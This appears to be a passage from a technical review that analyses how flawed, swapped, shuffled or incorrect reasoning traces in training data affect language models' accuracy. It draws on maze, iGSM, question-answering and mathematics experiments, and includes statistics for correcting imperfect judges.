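Suppose a model derives the answer in 10% of its samples on a set of hard questions and guesses in the rest. Its derived answers are correct 90% of the time, and with four options, its guesses are correct 25% of the time. Out of 1,000 samples, a filter that keeps only correct answers keeps 90 derivations and 225 guesses, so 71% of what it keeps are guesses. If the answer is free-form and guesses are correct only 1% of the time, the filter keeps 90 derivations and 9 guesses, so 9% are guesses.

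Before filtering, the odds of a guess were nine to one in both cases. Whatever the starting odds, the filter multiplies them by g/p, which is 0.28 for the four options and 0.011 for the free-form answer. The filter therefore always lowers the share of guesses if derivations succeed more often than guesses do, but on hard enough questions there are so many guesses that they still make up most of the traces that pass. Consistent with this, *ReasoningFlow* reports that traces with errors were much more likely to end in the right answer on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, than on AIME, where the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. On a multiple-choice question, for example, a model could write down the wrong structure for a molecule and still pick the right option.

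Free-form answers may also be easier to guess than they look. An iGSM answer is one of 23 numbers, so a random guess should be right about 4% of the time. But a model that always answers 0 is right about 15% of the time, because any product with a zero in it is zero. Competition problems often have a natural candidate answer, such as "only n = 1", which a solver can reach by trying a few small cases. This is probably part of why the rate for Omni-MATH is so high.

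Drawing more samples adds more bad traces on questions the model cannot solve, because every correct answer to such a question comes from a bad trace. Uesato and colleagues drew 96 samples per problem. If each sample has a 1% chance of being right by luck, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.99⁹⁶, or 62%. A developer who then keeps one correct sample per question, so that easy questions don't dominate the dataset, gives the lucky trace the same weight as a sound one.

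The calculation treats every sample as either a derivation or a guess, but many real solutions are sound except for one gap. It also assumes that the writer did not know the answer. When the writer could already see the answer, g is close to 1 and the filter removes almost nothing.

### Correcting for an imperfect judge

A judge's flags are not a rate of bad traces, because some flags are false and some bad traces escape. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and their correction works here. Let π be the true share of bad traces, s the judge's sensitivity (the share of bad traces that it flags) and c its specificity (the share of good traces that it passes). The share it flags is

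f = sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π)

and solving for π gives

π = (f + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 flags 20% of traces. Then the true share of bad traces, π, is 0.1/0.7, or about 14%. In 1,000 traces, about 143 would be bad. The judge would flag 114 of those and 86 of the 857 good ones, for a total of 200.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | True rate if the judge flags 20% | True rate if it flags 30% |
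|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 20% | 33% |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 14% | 29% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 33% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0% | 33% |

The flat 30% in Ding and colleagues' training run could thus reflect a true share of bad traces anywhere from 17% to 56% under fairly ordinary assumptions. If the judge's specificity were as low as 0.7, there could have been no bad traces at all, though the researchers' manual review of flagged samples makes that very unlikely.

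Real judges vary at least as much as those in the table. Zhang and colleagues compared several with ProcessBench's human labels. On OlympiadBench, OpenAI's o1-mini passed 95.6% of the sound solutions and found the first wrong step in 80.2% of the flawed ones. Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview passed only 54.6% and found 61.4%. The figures for flawed solutions understate sensitivity, because the judge had to identify the exact step, not just notice an error. Taken at face value, though, QwQ's figures would make the denominator of the correction 0.16, and an error of one percentage point in the flagged share would then shift the estimate by about six points.

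Zhang and colleagues tested 11 process reward models, which are graders trained to score individual steps, on flawed solutions with correct answers, the kind that matter for outcome filtering. Nine of the models found the wrong step less than half the time on average. The other two, which were the team's own, averaged 54% and 58%.

Judges can also flag too few steps. Wang and colleagues tested judges on Hard2Verify, a set of solutions to advanced competition problems in which people had marked every wrong step. Of the steps that Claude Opus 4.6 flagged, 81.7% were wrong, but it found only 62.5% of the wrong steps. These figures imply that it flagged about three quarters as many steps as there were wrong steps (62.5/81.7).

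In *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts*, two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, agreed on 228 of 239 correct-answer solutions, which shows that the rubric was clear enough to apply consistently. However, both judges could still miss the same subtle error. Measuring their sensitivity and specificity requires comparing their judgments with careful human labels on traces like those in the corpus.

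### What a corpus-wide estimate would need

A credible estimate would start from an inventory of everything the model trained on and give separate figures for pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A single average over mathematics, chat and medicine would hide the differences between them, so each source needs its own random sample. Reinforcement learning has no fixed dataset to sample from, so the developer would have to save a random portion of the rewarded samples during the run.

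Estimating a rate of about 15% to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 1,200 traces from each source if the judge makes no mistakes. With the judge from the worked example, it takes about 3,200, even if researchers know its sensitivity and specificity exactly. Shortcuts tend to recur on the same problems, so the traces should come from as many different questions as possible.

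Measuring the judge's sensitivity is probably the expensive part. If 5% of traces are bad, experts who label 1,000 of them will find only about 50 bad ones to test the judge on. ProcessBench suggests that experts will also disagree about many traces on hard mathematics. The estimate should include the disputed traces as a separate category, since leaving them out would bias the result in an unknown direction.

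Researchers also have to choose between counting examples and counting tokens. In a hypothetical corpus, 90% of the traces are 500 tokens long and 5% of these are mismatched, while the other 10% are 10,000 tokens long and 40% of these are mismatched. Mismatched traces then make up 8.5% of the examples but 29% of the tokens. In real corpora, too, long traces tend to accompany hard problems, where errors are most common.

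Text can be spread unevenly across records, as it was in the Nemotron chat data. *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* dropped 9,158 of these records because they were longer than 8,192 tokens. They made up 1.7% of the records but held at least 75 million tokens, prompts included. The remaining 536,258 records had about 906 million trained tokens in total.

A count by example measures how often a trace that fails to justify its answer appears in training. A count by token is closer to how the training loss adds up, although the loss formula showed that a few surprising tokens can matter more than many predictable ones. An estimate should therefore give both counts and state which tokens it treats as bad. A 10,000-token trace with one false line near the end could contribute all 10,000 tokens to the token count, or only the thirty or so in that line.

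## Training on unrelated or scrambled traces

Suppose a model trains on multiple-choice questions with four equally likely options. In most examples the trace ends at the correct option, but in a fraction m of them a faulty script has attached a trace that ends at an option picked at random. A predictor that sees only the trace can do no better than to match the frequencies in the data. The option where the trace ends is correct in all the sound examples and, by luck, in a quarter of the others, so the ideal probability for it is

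P(the trace's option is correct) = (1 − m) + m/4

If m is 0.2, this is 0.85, and the other three options get 0.05 each. If m is 1, it is 0.25, the same as for every other option, so the trace provides no evidence.

A real model also sees the question. Suppose the question alone would justify 90% confidence in option A, with the rest spread evenly over the other options, and the trace ends at B. When m is 0.2, Bayes' rule gives A a probability of 59% and B 37%, so a fairly confident answer from the question can outweigh a trace that is right 85% of the time. When m is 1, the trace leaves A at 90%. A model then minimizes the answer term of the training loss by ignoring the trace, so a perfect learner trained only on unrelated traces should end up exactly as accurate as one trained on answers alone.

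The results of the two main experiments differ from this prediction in opposite directions. Training on unrelated traces gave 83.3% accuracy on mazes, compared with 10.0% for training on answers alone. On school-style word problems, the corresponding figures were 81.7% and 87.6%.

### Content and computation

A trace can help through its content or merely through its length. Most language models are transformers, which pass every token through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, the calculation at one position can use results from earlier positions. A model that answers immediately has only the positions of the question. If another 200 tokens come before the answer, it has 200 more positions in which to calculate and store results, whatever those tokens are. Even meaningless tokens therefore allow more calculations side by side. Meaningful tokens also allow a longer sequence of calculations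 that build on each other, because once a model has written "21 manatees", the number 21 goes back in at the first layer and the next calculation can start from it.

Filler tokens are meaningless tokens, usually dots, that replace a trace. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, tested them on a puzzle called 3SUM. The input is a list of digit groups, such as 01, 10, 73 and 27, and the question is whether any three groups add up to zeros when you add each column separately and keep only the last digit. Here 10, 73 and 27 do, because both columns sum to 10. On lists of 12 three-digit groups, a small transformer reached 100% accuracy with dots before the answer, but only 66%, near chance, when it answered immediately, even with five times as many training steps.

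In theory, dots extend what a transformer can compute less than a long written trace can. A transformer that answers immediately can only solve problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that a wide circuit of fixed depth can solve. Pfau and colleagues explain that adding dots keeps a transformer inside this class, although it probably lets it solve more of the problems there. A sufficiently long written trace can take it outside. A standard example of a problem outside the class is deciding whether two points in a network are connected, which is close to solving a maze. But the theory is about what happens as problems grow, so it doesn't establish what a model can do on a grid of fixed size.

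Models also had trouble learning to use dots. Those that succeeded spent half their training on written traces listing the sum of every pair of groups, which a transformer can calculate in parallel. Models trained on dots alone stayed at about 71% on lists of 14, no better than models that answered immediately. When the steps in the written traces depended on earlier results, as they usually do in human reasoning, the benefit did not carry over to dots in eight of nine runs.

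A pause token works similarly, but the model learns what the token should do. *Think before you speak* (2023) inserts pause tokens at random places in the pretraining text and leaves them out of the loss, so the model never has to predict one. According to Puduppully and colleagues' summary, performance improved when both pretraining and fine-tuning included pauses, but the number of pauses had to be tuned for each task. Adding pauses only in fine-tuning gave mixed results.

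Lanham and colleagues found in 2023 that replacing a trace with dots gave their pretrained model no benefit. Some larger models have since benefited from such filler. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, put dots or counting sequences between the question and the answer. This raised accuracy on small systems of equations from 31.1% to 61.0% for DeepSeek V3, a 671-billion-parameter model that had not been trained to use filler, and from 18.4% to 36.4% for Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model. Qwen 3 480B gained a little on one task and nothing on addition.

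To check that computation at the dots contributed to the answer, Brauer and colleagues copied the model's stored internal results at the dots from one problem into another. The first problem's answer then ranked much higher among the possible outputs for the second. With 100 dots on a simple addition task, the model gave the first problem's answer in 13% of cases. So a large pretrained model can do useful computation at positions whose text is unrelated to the problem. The text still matters somewhat, since performance plateaued about ten points lower with scrambled counting or alphabet sequences than with orderly ones.

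A swapped trace is a more demanding kind of filler than dots. The model has to predict each of its tokens, which takes up some of the model's capacity, and the tokens name things that could interfere with solving the real problem. Unlike dots, a swapped trace also gives the model practice in the domain's vocabulary and grammar.

### Swapped searches through mazes

Valmeekam and colleagues trained models to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. Their correct traces were logs from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps an open list of cells it could explore next. It repeatedly takes the cell with the lowest total of steps so far plus estimated steps remaining (the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal), closes it, and adds its free neighbours to the open list. The trace had a line for each cell added or closed, with its coordinates and both step counts. The answer was a complete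 path, which counted as correct if every move was legal and the last one reached the goal.

To make the swapped data, they shuffled the logs among the mazes. Each example kept its own maze and correct path, but the log between them recorded a search through another maze, with different walls and a different start and goal. The models used the design of a small Qwen model with the vocabulary reduced to 944 tokens, which left about 380 million parameters. They trained the models from random parameters on only the 500,000 training examples, with no ordinary text.

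One set of models trained on mazes generated by Wilson's algorithm, which have no loops. Another trained on grids with randomly placed walls, which can have loops. The test sets also included loop-free mazes generated by Kruskal's algorithm and by depth-first search, and cave-like maps generated by the Drunkard's Walk. The table gives the percentage of correct paths on 1,000 mazes of each kind.

| Training data | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's Walk | Random walls |
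|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, answer only | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random walls, correct traces | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random walls, swapped traces | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

None of the traces from the swapped models were valid. In about 60% of their outputs, the first error was closing a cell that was not on the open list, usually because the search did not begin at the start cell. In about a third, the search ran into a wall of the maze in the question.

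The difference between 79.9% and 83.3% on Wilson mazes is too small to mean much, because retraining can shift accuracy by more than that. When the researchers retrained the random-wall model on correct traces, using a different random start, its accuracy on random-wall mazes moved from 56.2% to 64.9%. The swapped model's lead on random-wall mazes is more reliable, since it scored 86.8% in a second run and 86.4% after a fresh shuffle of the traces.

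Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that unrelated traces can even generalise better than correct ones. The error counts suggest a more mundane explanation, that swapped models may do better because they write fewer malformed logs. Across the five test sets, 31% of the outputs from the random-wall model with correct traces broke the format of the log, against 4% for the swapped model. For the Wilson models, the figures were 36% and 10%. A model trained to search the maze it is given has to write a long log about an unfamiliar layout, and it can go wrong before it reaches an answer. In one test, a Wilson-trained model solved only five of 100 trivial problems with no maze between the start and the goal, and it often wrote until it hit its limit of 32,000 tokens. A swapped model has learned to write a log for some typical maze from its training data whatever the question, so an unfamiliar question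 is less likely to disrupt its output.

That would explain why correct traces did worse than swapped ones, but not why swapped traces did so much better than none. The swapped logs may have helped as filler by giving the model more token positions to compute in, since logs for Wilson mazes often run to thousands of tokens. They may also have helped as practice, because a log from any maze shows which coordinates are adjacent and how distances change from cell to cell. The answer-only model had to learn this from the finished paths. Training a model with dots in place of the swapped logs would separate the two explanations, because dots provide positions without practice, but neither the maze study nor the word-problem study includes that comparison. Pfau and colleagues had trouble teaching models to use dots, which slightly favours the practice explanation.

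### Mixing correct and swapped traces

Real training data is unlikely to contain only swapped traces, so mixtures are closer to practice. Valmeekam and colleagues trained further models on 50,000 Wilson mazes and varied the share of swapped traces. Accuracy fell when they swapped some of the traces, then recovered as the share grew. The model trained only on swapped traces was at least as accurate as the one trained only on correct traces.

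| Share swapped | Correct paths | Valid traces among correct paths | Correct paths after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 64.7% | 84.9% | 82.5% |
| 50% | 61.8% | 81.2% | 87.9% |
| 75% | 60.0% | 30.3% | 91.2% |

Kambhampati and colleagues, who include four of the five maze researchers, take the curve to mean that a model needs a consistent pattern in its training data, whether or not the pattern makes sense. Considering how an ideal predictor would behave gives some reason to look for a further explanation. It would recognize a swapped maze trace almost immediately, because the first cell the trace closes is not the start. It would then use the correct traces, ignore the others, and lose only some practice from the mixture.

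Much of the dip could come from the model having fewer examples of each skill. With a quarter of the traces swapped, 12,500 examples teach it to find a path after an unrelated log, and 37,500 teach it to search properly. When none or all of the traces are swapped, all 50,000 examples teach the same skill. If having fewer examples is the cause, the dip should shrink with more data, but it might not if the inconsistency itself is the cause. Results from a single dataset size can't distinguish these explanations, and differences of a few points between single runs are weak evidence about the curve's exact shape.

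The left end of the curve, where few traces are swapped, matters most for developers because a bug in a data script might attach the wrong trace to a small percentage of examples. However, even the mildest mixture in the table has a quarter of its traces swapped. By the ideal-predictor formula, swapping 2% of traces would lower the justified trust in a trace from 1 to 0.985, even if the model could not recognise the swapped ones.

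### Rewarding the answer alone

Valmeekam and colleagues also continued training several models with GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm behind DeepSeek's R1, on 10,000 new mazes. The model trained on correct random-wall traces improved from 40.8% to 63.7% on Wilson mazes, but the share of its correct answers that had valid traces fell from 89.0% to 52.1%.

Multiplying these figures gives the share of all attempts that had both a correct path and a valid trace, which fell from 36.3% before reinforcement learning to 33.2% afterwards. The share with a correct path but an invalid trace rose from 4.5% to 30.5%, so the entire gain in accuracy came from answers whose traces did not justify them. The same calculation leads to the same conclusion for random-wall mazes, where accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%.

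The checker is strict, so an invalid trace may still contain much of a real search. The error that became more common, closing a cell that was not on the open list, rose from 18% to 40% of outputs. A model can make this error by leaving out the line that adds the cell, even if the rest of its search is correct. The traces may therefore have become less accurate without becoming useless, unlike the swapped models' traces, which are entirely about a different maze.

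Trace validity does not always fall during reinforcement learning. In the model trained on correct Wilson traces, accuracy on Wilson mazes rose from 79.9% to 89.6%, and 97% to 98% of its correct answers still had valid traces. This is probably because the model had few invalid traces to reinforce. GRPO reinforces every token in a rewarded output, and when reinforcement learning began, only about 3% of the Wilson model's correct answers had invalid traces, compared with 19% for the random-wall model on the kind of maze it was practising.

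The swapped Wilson model also improved, from 83.3% to 99.5%, without ever producing a valid trace. So a model can become almost perfect at this task without ever writing out a search of the maze it is solving.

### Swapped and shuffled word problems

Puduppully and colleagues repeated the swap with iGSM, which generated the earlier problem about manatees in a salt marsh. A program can check every step of an iGSM solution. They trained models of 124 million parameters from scratch on problems of up to 15 operations and tested them on problems of up to 23. The swapped model's training data paired each problem with its own correct answer and the trace of an independently generated problem.

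They also scrambled traces by combining the first sentences into a single block, putting its tokens in random order, and leaving the remaining sentences intact. At the 30% setting, the first two of the five sentences about the marsh become a jumble of names, symbols and numbers, and the last three remain readable. Because the procedure scrambles whole sentences, the 10% setting scrambles 21% of the tokens.

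The table gives the percentage of correct answers. A model that always answered 0 would score about 15%.

| Operations | Correct traces | 10% shuffled | 30% shuffled | 100% shuffled | Swapped | No trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 15, mixed | 100.0 | 99.9 | 98.6 | 66.6 | 81.7 | 87.6 |
| 5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 84.6 | 96.5 | 98.2 |
| 8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.6 | 34.0 | 66.4 | 84.6 |
| 10 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 95.4 | 12.9 | 36.6 | 58.2 |
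| 15 | 98.8 | 98.5 | 74.9 | 4.8 | 19.9 | 24.7 |
| 20 | 83.3 | 83.9 | 43.5 | 1.8 | 16.5 | 18.0 |
| 23 | 58.0 | 60.1 | 27.8 | 1.2 | 17.4 | 17.7 |

The swapped model scored 81.7% partly because many of the test problems were short. Nearly half needed four operations or fewer, and both the swapped model and the model that wrote no trace solved almost all of them, so both could evidently do a few operations internally. At every length from five operations up, the swapped model scored lower than the no-trace model, by more than 20 points at ten operations. Beyond the training range, neither did much better than a model that always answers 0.

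The swapped model seems to write nearly the same trace whatever the problem. In one problem, a bass has 11 of one bone, a shark has as many of another, and the model must find how many bones the shark has. The model wrote three sentences in which canned peas and canned broth have zero of everything, then gave the correct answer, 11. On a problem about lizards in a "newt nook", it wrote almost the same three sentences and correctly answered 7. Because the traces hardly change between problems, they can't contain information about the problem being solved.

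The traces are also short, so the swapped model may have had few extra positions to calculate in. Puduppully and colleagues trained another model on swapped traces with the same number of operations as the problem, which should have taught it to write longer traces for harder problems. It did no better, scoring 81.4% on problems in the training range and 19.2% at 15 operations, so the extra unrelated text apparently didn't help.

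Light shuffling did almost no damage, although no trace with a shuffled block can pass the checker. With 30% of sentences shuffled, the model still scored 74.9% at 15 operations, three times the score without a trace. These traces are invalid because their opening is unreadable, but they still contain useful calculations. The shuffled block has the right names and values, the early steps tend to be the easy ones, and the last steps remain in order. Kambhampati and colleagues cite a related result from Dualformer, which improved accuracy by training on A* logs with steps removed.

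Complete shuffling was worse than swapping, even though the shuffled tokens came from the right problem. The training loss suggests this is because a shuffled trace still contains the correct answer, so a model can lower the loss by learning to find it there. When the model is tested, it has to write the shuffled trace itself, and it can include the right answer only if it has already worked it out. Swapped traces don't allow this shortcut because they come from other problems. Models trained on heavily shuffled traces also often failed to stop writing on the longest problems, which is why they scored below the 15% that a model would get by always answering 0.

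In a further experiment, the training traces correctly calculated every quantity in the problem, including those the question did not need. On problems of 15 operations, the resulting model calculated about 2.5 unnecessary quantities per trace, while the model trained on minimal traces calculated almost none. The model trained on the fuller traces was also about ten points less accurate on these problems. It was about ten points more accurate on problems of 23 operations, but two identical runs with ordinary traces also differed by ten points on problems of that size.

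### Bad traces after clean training

When the iGSM model trained only on valid traces answered correctly, its trace was invalid 0.5% of the time on problems with 15 operations, 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% at 23. Doubling the training to 200,000 steps barely changed these rates. Valmeekam and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained a maze model on shorter searches and tested it on longer ones. The share of its correct answers with valid traces fell from 87.9% to 51.8%.

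At 23 operations, the iGSM model had 750 correct answers with invalid traces. In 352 of them, the trace did not parse, for example because it used a capital U after defining only a lowercase u. In 377, the trace was well formed but some step used the wrong quantity. In 234 of these, the error did no harm because the wrong quantity happened to have the same value as the right one. In another 119, a later step multiplied the wrong value by zero. None of the 750 traces contained an arithmetic error.

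Zeros are so common in iGSM that a mistake that would make the answer to an ordinary word problem wrong can leave an iGSM answer unchanged. The figure of 31.6% therefore probably overstates how often answers to other kinds of problems would stay correct despite such mistakes. The direction of the change should generalize better than the figure, since errors in a trace become more likely as problems move beyond what the model has practised.

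### Why the two studies disagree

The two models trained on swapped traces were about equally accurate on problems like those in training, at 83.3% for the maze model and 81.7% for the word-problem model. The disagreement comes from the baselines they are compared with, since training on answers alone produced a very weak maze solver but a fairly good solver of word problems.

The amount of training may explain part of this. The iGSM models were trained on 51.2 million problems, with no repeats. The maze models had 500,000 distinct mazes and, at the stated batch size of 8, were trained on about 2 million examples, counting repeats. Answer-only examples also contain far fewer trained tokens than examples with logs. The answer-only maze model may therefore have learned too little about mazes. If so, the swapped logs made up for a shortage of training that the iGSM models did not have. Training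 the answer-only model for much longer would test this.

The tasks also differ in when the model can calculate. An iGSM answer is one number, so the model must finish its calculations before writing it. A maze answer is a long series of moves, and each move the model writes becomes input for the next, so it can keep calculating as it writes. The maze model can therefore still work step by step after an unrelated log, which helps explain how a swapped maze model could reach 99.5%. This does not explain why the model trained on answers alone did poorly, since that model also wrote out its moves.

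Puduppully and colleagues favor problem length as the explanation for the different results outside the training distribution. The unfamiliar mazes had a different structure but the same 30 × 30 grid, while the harder word problems needed longer sequences of dependent calculations. When a model can't do all of those calculations in a single pass, it needs to write down intermediate results, and a trace from an unrelated problem doesn't let it do that. The maze researchers tested longer searches only with correct traces, so nobody knows whether their models trained on swapped traces would have collapsed too. Length cannot fully explain the difference, however, because the iGSM model trained on swapped traces already did worse than the one trained without traces at five operations.

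Both studies swapped every trace, so consistency cannot explain the disagreement. The finding that light shuffling is harmless in iGSM also doesn't conflict with the U-shaped curve for mazes. In iGSM, 10% of the sentences within every training trace were shuffled, whereas the maze mixtures combined entirely correct traces with entirely unrelated ones.

The studies are not fully independent, either. Palod and Kambhampati are authors of both.

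### From small models to pretrained ones

The maze results show that training small models from scratch can succeed even when the traces have nothing to do with the problem. They are a counterexample to the argument that a model must be reasoning through its traces because training on traces made it more accurate.

But a model trained only on maze logs starts with no tendency to treat a log as matching its maze. A pretrained model has been trained on many arguments followed by their own conclusions, so it probably begins fine-tuning with some tendency to rely on traces, which training on swapped examples would have to undo. It may also already be able to solve the problem. Puduppully and colleagues say that extrapolating directly from their models to the most capable ones is unwarranted.

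Valmeekam and colleagues ran the closest replication, a smaller experiment with the pretrained model Qwen3-8B. They rewrote the A* logs as English sentences and fine-tuned the model on 50,000 Wilson mazes by training a small set of added parameters.

| Fine-tuning data | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's Walk | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 14.5 | 0.2 |
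| Answer only | 99.7 | 98.5 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Correct traces | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
| Swapped traces | 98.0 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

The researchers describe these results as largely consistent with those from the small models. As before, fine-tuning on swapped traces produced a model that solved nearly every Wilson maze without writing a valid trace. But the findings that made the original study surprising did not recur. Swapped traces no longer beat answers alone, except by half a point on random-wall mazes that hardly any model solved. They also no longer beat correct traces on unfamiliar mazes. On depth-first mazes, correct traces scored 99.3% and swapped traces 76.6%. On Drunkard's Walk maps, swapped traces scored 15 points below correct traces and 23 below no traces.

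This looks much more like the iGSM pattern, in which unrelated traces do little harm on familiar problems but hurt performance on some others. It also suggests that much of the original gain was due to the weak answer-only model. The researchers suggest that Qwen may have seen maze problems in pretraining and needed only to learn the answer format, in which case any trace would add little on the easier test sets. The experiment covers one model, and they call the results preliminary.

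The same group's question-answering experiments with pretrained models used traces that were wrong but about the right question. A model can't ignore such a trace as easily as an unrelated story.

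## Training on relevant traces with wrong steps

Most of the mismatched traces that pass outcome filtering are probably about the right question but contain a false step, so developers have more reason to worry about such traces than about swapped ones.

### Wrong facts before right answers

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, fine-tuned small models to answer questions about a passage. One passage lists a man's employers with dates, and the question asks where else he worked while he was at Haigazian University in 1965 and 1966. The correct trace first classifies the question as one about something that happened "during" something else, then copies the relevant fact, that he worked for the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. The incorrect trace gives the wrong class and copies the wrong fact, such as a job that ended in 1960. Both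 traces end with the correct answer, the museum.

The questions came from three datasets: CoTemp, about overlapping dates; MARCO, real search queries with long passages; and bAbI, short artificial stories. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Question set and model | Answer only | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp, Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
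| CoTemp, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| MARCO, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI, Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

Models trained on incorrect traces beat those trained on correct ones in three of the seven rows and lost in four. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that the correctness of the traces is not reliably connected to the accuracy of the answers. But in five rows the model trained on answers alone beat the model trained on correct traces, so correct traces gave no benefit there that errors could remove. Only Qwen on MARCO gained much from correct traces, and incorrect traces gave it about three quarters of that gain. Even this case is doubtful, because the answer-only Qwen model scored 3.4% where a smaller Llama model scored 33.4%. It may have failed for a reason other than poor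 reading, such as the format of its answers.

Traces often don't help outside mathematics. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on 18 tasks, with and without traces that GPT-3.5 wrote. They kept only traces that led to correct answers. The traces raised accuracy by more than 40 points on all four mathematics sets, but lowered it on 11 of the 18 tasks.

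Bhambri and colleagues also scored the two steps in the traces that their models wrote. On bAbI, the models trained on incorrect traces never retrieved the right facts, yet Qwen answered 95.2% of the questions correctly. This is the clearest evidence in the study that a model can learn to write a false trace and then ignore it. The CoTemp and MARCO scores are harder to interpret. On CoTemp, models trained to copy wrong facts still retrieved the right ones 57% and 74% of the time. On MARCO, the models trained on incorrect traces retrieved the right facts more often than those trained on correct traces. Either the scoring was too lenient or the traces labeled incorrect were partly correct.

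The paper reports that correct traces led to correct answers on only 28% of test problems, but it does not make clear what this is a percentage of. Its breakdown by question set is more informative. If those figures are shares of the correct traces, which best fits the other results, a correct answer followed about half of the correct traces on CoTemp, 5% to 7% on MARCO and about 95% on bAbI.

For the models trained on incorrect traces, there was no statistically significant association between a correct trace and a correct answer. An ideal predictor would largely ignore both incorrect and swapped traces.

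### Random digits and shuffled steps

Long mathematical traces are a better test, because they clearly improve accuracy. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, took 4,618 such traces with correct answers from Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, damaged them in various ways, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version. Before fine-tuning, the model averaged 54.2% on four mathematics benchmarks. (The paper's table gives 56.7%, but the four scores in the table average 54.2%, the figure given elsewhere in the paper.) Fine-tuning on undamaged traces raised the average to 66.3%.

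| Damage to the traces | Partial | Heavier | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random digits (50%, 70%, 100%) | 64.2 | 62.0 | 2.7 |
| Steps shuffled (33%, 67%, 100%) | 62.3 | 57.2 | 56.1 |
| Steps deleted (33%, 67%, 100%) | 62.3 | 53.5 | 49.5 |
| Steps replaced by steps from other problems (33%, 67%, 100%) | 63.7 | 52.0 | 44.5 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the content of a trace's steps matters little compared with its structure. Randomising 70% of the digits turned most of the arithmetic into nonsense but lowered the model's score by only about four points.

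There is a simple reason why a model might survive this. Suppose a script replaces a share c of the digits with random ones from 0 to 9. In any given place, the true digit then appears with probability

(1 − c) + c/10

and each of the other nine digits appears with probability c/10. When c is 0.7, the true digit has a probability of 0.37 and every other digit has 0.07. A model that can work out the true digit, and that writes whichever digit is most probable, will therefore still be right. When c is 1, all ten digits have a probability of 0.1, and the training data no longer favours the true one.

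This fits the results, in which scores fell slightly up to 70% and then collapsed. The model trained on fully random digits scored far below the untrained model, presumably because it had learned to write random digits in its answers too. The experiment therefore shows that random errors tend to average out, not that a model doesn't learn from the numbers. Errors that always go in the same direction would not average out.

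Shuffling whole steps did more harm, even though each step and the written-up solution after the trace were unchanged. More than 92% of the resulting model's responses began with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", when there was nothing yet to reconsider. The model trained on steps from other problems would announce a "Case 2" without a "Case 1". Li and colleagues classify this as damage to structure, but order is also part of validity, because a derivation justifies its answer only if earlier steps supply what later ones need. The results suggest that models learn a good deal from how steps depend on each other, which is hard to separate from what the steps mean.

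### Traces that end in wrong answers

Li and colleagues also trained a model on the same number of traces that all reached wrong answers. It averaged 63.1%, which they describe as only 3.2 points below the model trained on correct samples. This gap is about a quarter of the 12-point gain from training. Most of it comes from AIME 2024, where the model scored 30% instead of 40%, a difference of three problems on a 30-problem test.

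In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) studied such traces across several tasks. They sampled 64 solutions per problem from Gemma-2-27B, a Google model, and separated them by whether the answer was correct. They then fine-tuned smaller models on each group and on human-written solutions. The table shows the accuracy of the smallest Gemma model, which has 2 billion parameters. MBPP is a set of short programming problems, and in Countdown the model must combine three or four given numbers to reach a target.

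| Task | Human solutions | Model traces, wrong answers | Model traces, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| GSM8K | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| MBPP | 22% | 26% | 29% |
| Countdown | none available | 16% | 36% |

Surprisingly, training on wrong model traces works better than training on correct human ones. But the traces also differ in style. Gemma-2-27B's writing is closer to the smaller models' than human writing is, so its traces are easier for them to learn from. To test this, Chandra and colleagues had Gemma-2-27B paraphrase the human solutions to MATH without changing their content. Training on the paraphrases instead of the originals raised accuracy from 17% to 20% for the 2-billion-parameter model and from 30% to 37% for a 9-billion-parameter one.

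The two columns of model traces are roughly the same in style, and training on the traces with correct answers gave better results on every task except GSM8K. The two-point difference on GSM8K is not strong evidence, because each training set had only 594 examples and Chandra and colleagues report each run's highest test accuracy.

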